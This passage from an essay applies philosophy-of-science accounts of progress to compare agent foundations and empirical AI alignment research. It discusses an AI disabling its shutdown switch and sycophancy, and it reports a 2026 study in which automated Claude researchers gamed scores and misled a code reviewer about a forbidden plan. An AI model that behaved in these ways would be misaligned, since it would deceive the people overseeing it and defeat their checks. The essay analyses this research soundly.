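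On this view, a Kuhn loss matters only if scientists give up something they knew, which happened rarely, if at all, in the famous cases. Physicists who adopted Debye's account of dispersion still knew the frequencies at which anomalous dispersion occurs, because they could measure them. They had lost an explanation that was mostly false.

Bird has more trouble with a series of false theories that keep getting better, such as those of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Kepler. He answers that when a theory is approximately true, scientists can know that it is approximately true. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and holds a rival view, objects that scientists usually make exact claims and don't know at the time how large a margin of error would make them true. Astronomers also rejected Ptolemy's theory outright rather than keeping it as an approximation.

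Bird's definition removes most losses from the tally, but to compare amounts of knowledge, he also needs to give some items more weight than others. A list of 900 positions of Mars contains more known facts than a statement of its orbit, but few astronomers would prefer the list. In *Understanding the Progress of Science*, McCoy points out that items of knowledge are all alike in being knowledge, so something else must make some of them more valuable, and notes that Bird makes the same point.

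Other philosophers deny that progress requires justification. The physicist René Blondlot believed in N-rays, a kind of radiation that does not exist. Bird says that even if N-rays had existed, Blondlot's belief would not have been progress, because it rested on bad methods. Darrell Rowbottom replied in *N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress* (2008) that justification may be only a means to progress. Stegenga (2023), in *Justifying Scientific Progress*, instead drops the requirement of truth and treats a change in justification as progress. Dellsén and Norton, in *Dejustifying Scientific Progress*, object that evidence can be misleading, and that scientists can lose or destroy it.

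### What people call progress

Moti Mizrahi and Wesley Buckwalter tested whether other people share Bird's intuition, in an experiment published in 2014. About 400 people in the United States each read one of eight short stories about scientists looking for particles that travel faster than light. In every story a computer program succeeds, and the particles really exist. The stories differed in three ways:

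- The program succeeded either during routine work or because of a power surge.
- The scientists either worked out afterwards how the program had done it or could not.
- The program either proved with an equation that the particles exist or physically accelerated particles past the speed of light.

People rated progress at about 5.8 on average when the scientists worked out what had happened and 4.6 when they didn't. The average was almost the same whether the program had succeeded by routine (5.2) or by accident (5.3).

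This is some evidence that people want more than a true result. It is less clear that they want justification, because scientists who work out how a program reached its result also understand it better. Choi, in *Progress in Science*, calls such evidence only suggestive. The evidence is even weaker on Kuhn losses, since the scientists in these stories gave up no earlier solution and nobody had to weigh a gain against a loss.

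Mizrahi has also studied how scientists write. An earlier study, quoted on downes.ca, found that they use "knowledge" and "understanding" significantly more often than "truth". In *The Contemporary Scientific Progress Debate in Philosophy of Science*, Mizrahi tests Niiniluoto's view that know-how belongs to technology and not to scientific progress. Mizrahi counted journal articles from 1900 to 2020 that contained phrases such as "know that" or "know how". The two totals, grouped by decade, rose together, with a correlation of 0.99 in each of two databases. Mizrahi takes this as evidence against Niiniluoto's sharp distinction. But journals published far more articles in later decades, so almost any two common phrases would show a similar correlation.

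Interviews might be more informative than word counts. In *Learning Curves in Orbit*, Stuart and Winters used qualitative methods to study how space scientists think about AI. The scientists cared mainly about whether it helped them solve specific problems and extended their abilities, which best fits a problem-solving account of progress. However, people asked about a tool are likely to talk about what they can do with it, whatever their view of progress.

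### Closeness to the truth

Niiniluoto measures progress by truthlikeness, so one false theory can improve on another. The measure starts with a question and a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A theory may leave several of them open. Its truthlikeness is

1 − (*am* + *bt*),

where *m* is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer the theory allows, and *t* is the total distance of all the answers it allows, as a share of the total for the whole list. The weights *a* and *b* are positive and add up to no more than 1. The first term penalises a theory for missing the truth, and the second for leaving wrong answers open.

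Suppose the question is how many planets there are, the possible answers run from 1 to 20, and the true answer is 8. The largest possible error is 12 planets, and the errors of all twenty answers add up to 106. One astronomer thinks there are exactly 9 planets, so *m* = 1/12 and *t* = 1/106. Another thinks there are between 6 and 12, so *m* = 0 and *t* = 13/106. Niiniluoto finds that making *a* twice as large as *b* often gives reasonable results. With *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, the vaguer answer is more truthlike, by 0.96 to 0.94. With *a* = *b* = 1/2, the precise but wrong answer is more truthlike, by 0.95 to 0.94. The measure therefore also requires a choice about how to weigh avoiding error against ruling out alternatives.

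A Kuhn loss reduces truthlikeness if the old theory's answer was close to the truth and the new theory leaves the question open. Newton's laws are therefore less truthlike than Descartes's theory on the directions in which the planets orbit, but far more truthlike on the shape of the orbits. To say which theory is closer to the truth overall, we would have to decide how much each question counts. For the theories with 30 and 20 solutions, that means weighting each of 45 problems, which is the old difficulty.

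Niiniluoto explains the disagreement over Bird's thought experiment well by distinguishing real progress from estimated progress. Real progress is an increase in truthlikeness, while estimated progress is an increase in expected truthlikeness, which is a theory's average truthlikeness across the possible answers, weighted by how probable the evidence makes each one. Replacing a false theory with a true one is real progress, but it may look like a step backwards on the evidence of the time. Laudan's count is more plausible as a rough guide to estimated progress, though he would not have described it that way.

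### Better understanding

Finnur Dellsén holds that science progresses when understanding increases. In his original version, to understand something is to grasp how to explain and predict aspects of it correctly. Scientists need not have justified the explanation, or even believe it. Dellsén counts Einstein's explanation of Brownian motion as an increase in understanding without an increase in knowledge. Learning of a spurious statistical correlation, by contrast, adds knowledge but not understanding. Bird objects that astronomers make progress by cataloguing stars, even when the catalogue explains nothing.

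If the old theory's explanations were badly wrong, Dellsén can dismiss most of the 25 losses. But a false theory may predict well, and losing good predictions would reduce understanding. In Dellsén's later version, understanding requires a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive grasp of what depends on what. If the new theory is more accurate about 20 phenomena and the old one covered 30, someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

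McCoy's version gives problem-solving a role again. McCoy thinks of theories as tools and of understanding as the ability to use them to describe and explain things. Someone who memorised all three volumes of Steven Weinberg's *The Quantum Theory of Fields* would not thereby understand the theory. Scientists show their understanding by solving problems, and their solutions indicate how much understanding an established paradigm has already given them or, during a revolution, how much a new one might give. The theory with 20 solutions could therefore have more potential, but McCoy gives no scale for comparing that potential with the other theory's longer record.

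Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress without Problems*, asks what problem-solving contributes to this account. If it only helps scientists choose the paradigm that will give them most understanding, it promotes progress but isn't itself progress. If understanding consists of solving problems, then doctors who used the theory of the four humours to explain why bloodletting cured diseases improved their understanding, even though they had misunderstood. We could require that the problems be real and the solutions approximately true, but Dellsén sees no reason to then keep problem-solving as a "middleman" between progress and an accurate picture of the world.

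That objection is fair against defining progress by solved problems, but weaker against using them to measure it. We can check whether a theory gives the right position for Mars without knowing how accurately it represents the world, just as we can measure temperature with a thermometer without defining temperature as the height of the mercury.

### Useful problems

Shan defines progress in terms of problems but does not count them. On the 2019 definition, science progresses if scientists propose problems that are more useful, together with their solutions. A way of posing and solving problems is useful if others can repeat it and it gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and finding more testable ones in more areas. In *The Functional Approach* (2022), Shan calls such a way of working an exemplary practice and lists four virtues: repeatability, new problems, the promise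 of solving problems, and links between disciplines.

Shan's main case is the move from Darwin's theory of heredity to Mendel's. Nobody had a reliable way to test Darwin's gemmules by experiment, even after Hugo de Vries revised the theory in 1889. By contrast, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak successfully repeated Mendel's crosses, and de Vries extended the approach to other plants. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon was unconvinced, partly because he could not repeat Mendel's way of telling dominant characters from recessive ones.

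Darwin had also tried to explain how an amputated limb regrows, and Mendel's laws have nothing to do with that. If we are lenient about what counts as a solution, this is a Kuhn loss. Under Shan's definition, the loss does not count against progress as long as the new practice is more useful. Here the approach does better than a tally, because Mendel's hypotheses were easier to test however we divide the two men's questions, whereas the tally's result depended on that division.

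Shan concludes that a qualitative notion of usefulness makes it unnecessary to weigh problems, because we need only ask whether the new way of working solves any problem that the old one did not, and whether it leads to more testable problems across more areas. In the case with 30 and 20 solutions, the new theory solves 15 problems that the old one did not. But the old theory solves 25 that the new one does not, so a change back would also meet the first condition. The comparison then depends on which theory leads to more testable problems in more areas, and that requires counting. If one theory leads to 40 problems in two areas and the other to 10 problems in six, we also have to decide how to weigh the number of areas against the number of problems.

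Shan can do without weighing only when one practice is better in every respect, or so much better in some that nobody would dispute the result. Mendel's practice may have met this condition by 1910, but Weldon disputed its superiority in 1902. Shan accepts that a practice can be useful to one community and not to another, so people who disagree about which problems matter may also disagree about usefulness. Bird and Dellsén add that some progress, such as the discovery of X-rays, involves no new exemplary practice.

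### The aims of particular sciences

Choi doubts that science has a single aim. Academic scientists often want knowledge or understanding, while medical researchers want effective treatments and military researchers want weapons. Choi therefore prefers to speak of "progress in science", which scientists make when they achieve, or get closer to, aims that are good and not trivial. Between 1975 and 1988, US senator William Proxmire gave out Golden Fleece Awards for wasteful public spending, often to scientific projects. Choi doesn't defend Proxmire's choices, but agrees that some aims in science are not worth achieving.

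On this view, a Kuhn loss matters to the extent that the lost solution served a good aim. When chemists gave up phlogiston, they lost an explanation of what metals have in common. That loss didn't affect people whose aim was to recover metal from a calx, because Lavoisier's theory also implied that they should add charcoal.

Choi builds on how Philip Kitcher changed his mind about progress. In 1993 Kitcher defined progress by goals that everyone shares or ought to share. By 2015 Kitcher had given up this definition because a change may advance some goals and set back others. Kitcher asked, "How do you do the accounting?" Kitcher now judges each step by the problems that particular people face at the time. If the 15 gains are predictions that sailors need and the 25 losses are explanations that philosophers wanted, the change is progress for navigation and a setback for natural philosophy.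 For many purposes that is more informative than a total. But someone who funds both navigation and natural philosophy from a single budget still has to decide how much each aim is worth.

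## Listing the problems of agent foundations and empirical alignment research

Anyone who funds AI alignment research has to make this kind of choice between agent foundations and empirical work. Comparing the two by problems solved requires a list of problems and a record of each field's progress on them. The entries here describe both fields, and the evidence about them, as of the end of 2026.

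Most of these entries are problems of design, such as how confident a machine should be in an unproved theorem or how to stop a chatbot from flattering people. They are not empirical problems in Laudan's sense, because they are not facts that need explaining. The test of a solution therefore has to change a little, from whether a theory entails a fact to whether someone has a method that meets a stated condition.

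### Are they research traditions?

Agent foundations fits Laudan's definition of a research tradition fairly well. Its researchers assume that very different minds can usefully be treated as agents with beliefs and goals, and they think people should understand such agents mathematically before building powerful ones. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) defended this approach with an analogy from chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea gave programmers a standard to approximate with shortcuts.

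Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, found it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to agent foundations research, since the powerful agents it studies don't exist yet. An anonymous reader objected that researchers could test a theory of agency on people and current AI models.

Empirical alignment researchers share a method more than a view of what exists. They train or test a model, measure what it does and compare the result with a baseline. A tradition based mainly on method is looser, but its members agree on what a good result looks like, which is the main requirement for counting problems solved and lost.

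The boundary between agent foundations and empirical alignment research isn't sharp. Taylor et al. (2016) worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares and Fallenstein also wrote for, but they chose eight research areas for machine learning systems, many of which already interested the wider field. People also still work on agent foundations, so empirical research is its rival and not strictly its successor. A "lost" problem here must therefore mean one that agent foundations has solved and empirical research has not.

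### The problems of agent foundations

Soares and Fallenstein listed fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem, under six topics. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, covered much of the same material and named ten major open problems in four groups. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, as any real machine would be. So the field has four, six, ten or fifteen problems, depending on which list we use and whether we count problems or groups. The six problems described here, counting uncertainty about logical facts, appear in some form in both texts or follow directly from them.

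One problem is to design an agent that accepts correction, a property called corrigibility. A machine that gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. If being switched off earned it 12 points, it would have a reason to press the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which roughly means making the two outcomes worth the same to the machine. Soares and Fallenstein called this a partial solution. One difficulty is that an exactly indifferent machine has no reason to keep the switch working. Demski and Garrabrant still listed corrigibility as an open problem in 2019.

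A second problem is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, including its own improved version. It can't work out everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. It needs a general reason for trust. It can't rely on a proof that the successor reasons in a similar way and that this way of reasoning is sound, because Gödel and later logicians showed that a sufficiently powerful formal system that proves its own soundness is inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason may put off a task for ever, believing they can always do it later. By 2019 theorists had solutions only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome.

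Agents that other agents can copy or predict raise a third problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, both make the same choice, so it does better by cooperating. An agent using standard causal reasoning would still defect, because neither player's choice physically affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein report a partial success by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who designed programs that read each other's source code. Some of these programs cooperate with each other in a single round, and no opponent can exploit them.

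The general difficulty is saying what would happen if an agent did something its program rules out. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. It takes the $5 only if it proves that this pays more. It seems certain to take the $10, but it could take the $5 if it proved the statement *P*: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

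- If the agent found a proof of *P*, it would take the $5.
- *P* would then be true. Its first half would obviously hold, and its second half would hold because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
- So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove this.
- By a theorem of Martin Löb's, whenever a system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, it can prove *P*.

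Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, since the proof is valid. Demski and Garrabrant knew of no satisfactory general fix.

The fourth problem is how an agent can keep its goal when its picture of the world changes. Suppose programmers tell an agent to make diamond, and define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the agent later adopts a quantum theory in which nothing corresponds neatly to the old atoms, it has to work out what counts as diamond in the new theory. This resembles Kuhn's question about whether Newton's "mass" has a counterpart in Einstein's theory, except that here a machine has to act on the answer. The problem was open in 2014 and in 2019.

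The fifth concerns agents that pursue a measure of what people want instead of the thing itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe a partial remedy called quantilization. Start with a trusted way of choosing actions at random, for which the measure overstates an action's value by at most *c* on average. Then choose at random from only the best-scoring fraction *f* of those actions. The expected overstatement is at most

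*c*/*f*.

If *c* is 0.02, choosing from the top tenth limits expected harm to 0.2, while choosing from the top hundredth limits it only to 2. The guarantee gets weaker as the agent optimizes harder. It also requires a trusted starting point and a known value of *c*, and Demski and Garrabrant had no general way of getting either.

These statuses are mostly seven years old, so a count for 2026 should treat them as provisional.

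### What logical induction solved

The field's most complete result concerns uncertainty about logical facts. Someone who knows exactly how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π may still not know whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of ignorance, because it requires *B* to be at least as probable as *A* whenever *A* implies *B*. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing the calculation.

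*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this demand with a weaker one about betting. It treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. If a share in some conjecture costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50 cents, even a trader who knows nothing about the conjecture can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1 once it is settled.

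A reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited sum. The traders may use any strategy computable in polynomial time, which rules out strategies whose calculations grow too quickly as the days pass. A slow process keeps proving theorems, and the reasoner has to price them well before they are proved.

Good habits of reasoning follow from this one condition. Suppose no quick calculation predicts the late digits of π, and the market keeps pricing the claim that the next digit is a 7 at 7 cents. About one such claim in ten will pay $1, so a trader who keeps buying makes an average of 3 cents a share forever. The condition rules that out, so the price must approach 10 cents.

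Statements about the market itself need more care. Take the statement "On day *n*, this statement costs less than 50 cents." At 49 cents it is true and worth $1, and at 50 cents it is false and worth nothing. If traders bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every price from 50 cents up, there would be no price at which buying and selling balanced. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required every strategy to change continuously with the price, which guarantees a balancing price. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day sets prices that this trader can't exploit.

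They proved that the algorithm works, and compared it with seventeen properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. A computer can carry out the method | Met by design |
| 2–11. Consistency in the limit, calibration, trust in one's own future beliefs and seven others | Met, as consequences of 1 and 12 |
| 12. No practical betting strategy can exploit the reasoner | Met by design |
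| 13. Confidence in a general claim approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances | Not met, and incompatible with 1 and 2 |
| 14. The method is efficient enough to use | Not met |
| 15. The reasoner can concentrate on the questions that matter to a decision | Not met |
| 16. It gives sensible answers about impossible situations | Unclear |
| 17. A new theory gets credit for explaining old evidence | Met only in a weak sense |

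A count should leave out property 13, since no method could have it along with the first two. Properties 14 and 15 are real gaps. Garrabrant and colleagues described the running time as "abysmal", and no one can calculate in advance how long the prices will take to become good. They called the whole account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and left open whether simplified versions would work in practice.

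Property 16 matters for the agent choosing between $5 and $10. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, ordinary logic allowed any conclusion to follow from its falsity. An agent faces the same problem when it considers an action it provably won't take. Logical induction may give reasonable answers before a proof is found, but nobody had shown that it must.

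Logical induction could count as one solved problem, "logical uncertainty", or as twelve, one for each property. If problems are separate only when solving them requires separate assumptions, the count is two, because ten of the properties follow from the others. On a strict reading it might even be zero, since Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty as a step toward building reliable machines. But they also said that an ideal theory comes first, and by that standard logical induction solved the problem it was meant to solve.

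### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI's later history might seem to show whether this research succeeded. In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the agenda with six supporting papers. By July 2016, MIRI's researchers planned to spend about half their time on the machine learning agenda by Taylor and colleagues (*New paper*, 2016). In 2017 MIRI started another programme that relied more on engineering, and at the end of 2020 it reported that this programme had largely failed.

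MIRI (2024) says it began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to governance and public awareness in 2023. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that communication and policy had become MIRI's top priority. MIRI wanted governments to impose a very long halt on frontier AI development. That June, MIRI decided to part ways with its agent foundations team (MIRI, 2024), and a former member wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it.

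None of this shows that MIRI thought empirical research was doing better. Its stated reason for the change was that alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and the larger field included empirical researchers. In Laudan's terms, MIRI stopped pursuing agent foundations because it expected time to run out. It moved to policy work, which isn't a rival theory. One reader of the June newsletter asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring research that people would need during the pause it was calling for.

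In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group that includes Demski and Garrabrant and intends to work in the spirit of the old MIRI team. Gillen still thinks that our understanding of minds must change fundamentally before anyone can safely build superintelligent systems, so the main problems presumably remain open.

### The problems of empirical alignment research

Empirical alignment research has no founding list of problems like MIRI's, but *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) provides a convenient one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests could measure. These include deception, in which a model under pressure says something it knows to be false; sycophancy, in which it goes along with a user's mistaken belief; reward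 hacking; power seeking; social bias; and complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI systems could find ways to reduce these failures. For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, saw one another's results and tried again. Each method could use a single processor for about half an hour to retrain a small public model with two to seven billion parameters. The automated researchers were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

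The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The researchers combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would score 20 per cent across the two, and a method would score zero overall if it closed none of the gap on just one test.

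For each of the ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The automated researchers found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from some luck.

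These improvements also fall short of cures. In two sycophancy runs used as comparisons for other experiments, the full system closed only 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap. Training also lowered all ten models' scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The safety checks were too coarse to catch this, because they rejected a method only if the score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive the long further training that commercial models go through.

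Whether deception and sycophancy count as solved therefore depends on how we state the problem. The study solved the problem of finding training methods that reliably reduce them in small models, but building a model that doesn't deceive people is still an open problem. We could also count ten solutions, one for each failure, or a single solution for the automated method that found all ten.

Reading a model's internals has produced more specific successes. A language model works by transforming long lists of numbers, and researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in these numbers that governs whether a model refuses a request. The automated researchers combined edits to this direction with further training to make models resist jailbreaks. Finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal is much harder, partly because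 there is no independent way to check the answer. Chen and colleagues give this problem as an example of research that is hard to judge with benchmarks.

The same study has some early evidence about supervising models stronger than their supervisors. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released version. This is impressive for so little data, but the gap in ability was very small. The supervisor scored 156 on the study's ability index, and the model it trained scored 158. A much stronger model might misbehave in ways that the auditor would not recognise.

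The automated researchers' own behaviour is a recent failure to count against the tradition. The released Claude Opus 4.8 has had Anthropic's full alignment training, yet monitoring caught it cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the model reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it made training data that copied the format of a test, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan, writing of one, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern" (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, and only one, a lucky repeat, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Still, a model trained to be honest tried to deceive the people it worked for while researching how to prevent deception.

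Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that an agent penalised for deception would look for ways around the definition. They predicted the failure and perhaps partly explained it, but they had no method for preventing it. The failure is an anomaly in Laudan's sense for empirical research only if their account counts as a solution.

### Which side poses which problem

Several entries on the two lists have a common origin. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training agents to act on their users' intentions, cites Soares and Fallenstein as one source of its problem definitions. Demski and Garrabrant in turn list transparency and the oversight of capable systems among their problems. But experimenters usually changed a problem when they took it up. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, while Chen and colleagues measured how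 often a model says false things. A method could make false statements rare and still leave the model with an incentive to deceive.

The table calls such problems "translated". A dash means that a problem isn't on that side's list.

| Problem | Posed by | Status in agent foundations | Status in empirical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about logical facts | Agent foundations | Solved for an ideal reasoner, with no efficient method | — |
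| Decisions by copied or predicted agents | Agent foundations | Solved in special cases | — |
| Keeping a goal when the picture of the world changes | Agent foundations | Open | — |
| Accepting correction | Both, partly translated into reducing power seeking | Partial solution to a simplified case | Power seeking reduced in small models |
| Trusting or supervising a more capable system | Both, translated | Results for limited kinds of agent | Early success across a very small gap |
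| Pursuing a measure instead of the real goal | Both, translated into reducing reward hacking | A guarantee that depends on a trusted starting point | Reduced in small models |
| Deception | Both, translated | Open | Reduced in small models, still present in a released one |
| Understanding a model's internals | Both | Open | Some behaviours located and edited |
| Sycophancy | Empirical research | — | Reduced in small models |

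Counting each translated pair as one problem favours the side with the easier version. Someone who thinks the two versions are different problems should list them separately, which would turn the four translated rows into eight.

AI systems could in principle fill the gaps in the agent foundations column too, but as of late 2026 there seems to be no published case of one solving a problem on that list. The August study is weak evidence that they soon will. Its automated researchers had a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues chose the work partly because a benchmark could judge it more safely than a person could. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought nobody could safely delegate them to a machine. A computer can check a proof that an algorithm has a stated property, and could have done so for logical induction. But for corrigibility or the choice between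 $5 and $10, much of the unsolved problem is finding the right property to state.

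## Has empirical alignment research outperformed agent foundations?

The claim that empirical alignment research has outperformed agent foundations could mean several things. Empirical researchers might have solved more of the problems on their own list, more of the problems that both fields pose, or more of the problems that will matter once AI is far more capable than people. They might also have achieved more per researcher or per dollar. Some of these claims could be true and others false, so each needs its own score.

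### Scoring the claim

The scores below use the nine problems in the last section's table. The coding is illustrative, and researchers in either field could dispute much of it. Empirical research takes the place of the new theory, so *g* is the number of problems that only it has solved and *l* the number that only agent foundations has solved. Each anomaly takes off one point. The scores leave out conceptual problems, which both fields have. Experimenters assume that findings from today's models will hold for much more capable ones, and theorists assume that powerful AI will resemble an ideal agent closely enough for their theorems to apply.

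The results depend on what we accept as a solution:

- A lenient test gives credit for any published result that meets a stated condition, even if it covers only special cases or small models.
- An own-terms test gives a field credit for solving a problem as that field posed it. Theorists need an ideal theory, and experimenters need a training method that reliably reduces a failure in small models.
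- A demanding test gives credit only for a method that people could rely on with AI more capable than themselves.

On the lenient test, agent foundations has results on five problems: logical uncertainty, copied or predicted agents, accepting correction, trusting a successor, and pursuing a measure instead of the real goal. Empirical research has results on the last three, as well as on deception, understanding a model's internals, and sycophancy. Neither field has an answer for how an agent should keep its goal when its picture of the world changes.

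On the own-terms test, agent foundations has solved only logical uncertainty, while empirical research has solved four problems: reducing power seeking, reward hacking, deception and sycophancy. This test counts the theorists' and experimenters' versions of the four translated problems separately, which makes thirteen problems in all.

| Problems and test | *s* | *g* | *l* | Empirical research | Agent foundations | Empirical lead | *g*/*l* |
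|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, lenient | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | +2 | 1.5 |
| All thirteen, lenient | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 6 = −1 | +2 | 1.2 |
| The five on both lists, lenient | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | +4 | No losses |
| All thirteen, own terms | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 4 = −3 | +6 | 4 |
| Any list, demanding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | — |

Empirical research does best when we score each field on its own list. By the lenient test, it has results on all six of its problems, while agent foundations has them on five of its eight. In their own terms, experimenters have solved four of six and theorists one of eight. Some of the gap exists because experimenters picked problems that existing tests could measure.

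We should also be cautious about empirical research's lead on the five shared problems, because experimenters had restated most of them in easier forms. Neither field has fully solved any of the five as the theorists worded them.

To say who has solved more of what matters for very capable AI, we have to choose weights. Let *w* be the average importance of the two lost problems, compared with the three gained ones. On the lenient test with nine problems, the lead is

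2(3 − 2*w*),

so empirical research is ahead only if *w* is below 1.5. Someone who thinks sycophancy is a minor fault of chatbots could drop it, which leaves two gains, two losses and a tie. Someone who doubts that real AI will ever need a theory of logical uncertainty or of copied agents could drop those two instead, and the lead would rise to six.

The six-point lead on the own-terms test is no more reliable, despite its higher ratio. Logical induction can count as one solution or twelve, and the 2026 study of ten failures can count as one or ten. On those two results alone, the lead could range from 2(1 − 12) = −22 to 2(10 − 1) = +18.

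Empirical research is therefore ahead by most reasonable counts, but usually by a small margin. Both fields score zero on the demanding test, and people who worry mainly about very capable AI will probably care most about that result.

### Questions that drop out of the count

Under the own-terms test, eight of the thirteen problems remain unsolved, and six of those come from agent foundations. These six include how to make an agent accept correction, how it could trust a more intelligent successor, and how to remove its incentive to deceive. Laudan's rule does not penalize unsolved problems, so if everyone forgot these six, the count would still be four gains and one loss, and empirical research would still lead by six points.

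The change of direction in alignment research produced so few Kuhn losses mainly because agent foundations had few solutions to lose when most researchers turned to experiments. Empirical research therefore looks better the less the theorists had achieved. If theorists had solved all six problems first and experimenters had then ignored their work, there would have been seven losses against four gains, and empirical research would be six points behind.

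This seems a fair verdict on the work. A field shouldn't get credit for asking questions, because anyone can ask hard ones. Some of the theorists' questions may also rest on false assumptions, as the question about the earth's speed through the ether did. Neural networks don't choose by searching for proofs about their own programs, for example, so the puzzle about $5 and $10 might disappear for real systems, or at least need restating. But if we remove the idealised agent from the question about correction, we can still ask whether a capable AI system would let people switch it off. Researchers would be wrong to drop that question just because the first attempts to answer it used unrealistic mathematics.

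The rule is more misleading as a guide to what still needs doing. An unsolved problem about controlling AI could do a great deal of harm, whereas one about the planets leaves astronomers ignorant. If two bridge designs both collapse in high winds, we have no reason to prefer either, but we have a strong reason not to build them. Laudan's rankings can ignore such shared failures, but for alignment we should also report the number of unsolved problems. On the own-terms test, the count is four gains, one loss and eight problems still open.

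### Theory without experiments

Critics of agent foundations have a better argument than the count: the theory has not been connected to any real system, so nobody can tell whether its results are about anything. An anonymous critic made this case at length in August 2025, in reply to Alex_Altair's account of why the field does no experiments. The critic argued that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. Physicists found the equations that describe the world by checking them against observations. A theory of agency also has to describe how far people and AI models behave like agents, which we can't learn from proofs.

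Alex_Altair thinks agent foundations resembles the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what computers could do, apparently without experiments, and researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. On this view, researchers already have enough experience of agents and lack only the right concepts. The critic replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, since people have tried and failed to formalise many other ideas that seem just as clear.

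Another reader, aysja, defended the approach in the discussion of Alex_Altair's post by listing concepts that began with thought experiments or mathematics, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and information theory. The reader argued that most experiments come to nothing too, and that a low success rate doesn't settle the matter if the successes are valuable enough. This is a good answer to anyone who would rule out theory altogether. But the critic rightly said that scientists later tested Einstein's ideas, and the examples give much less support to a field that can't describe a relevant test.

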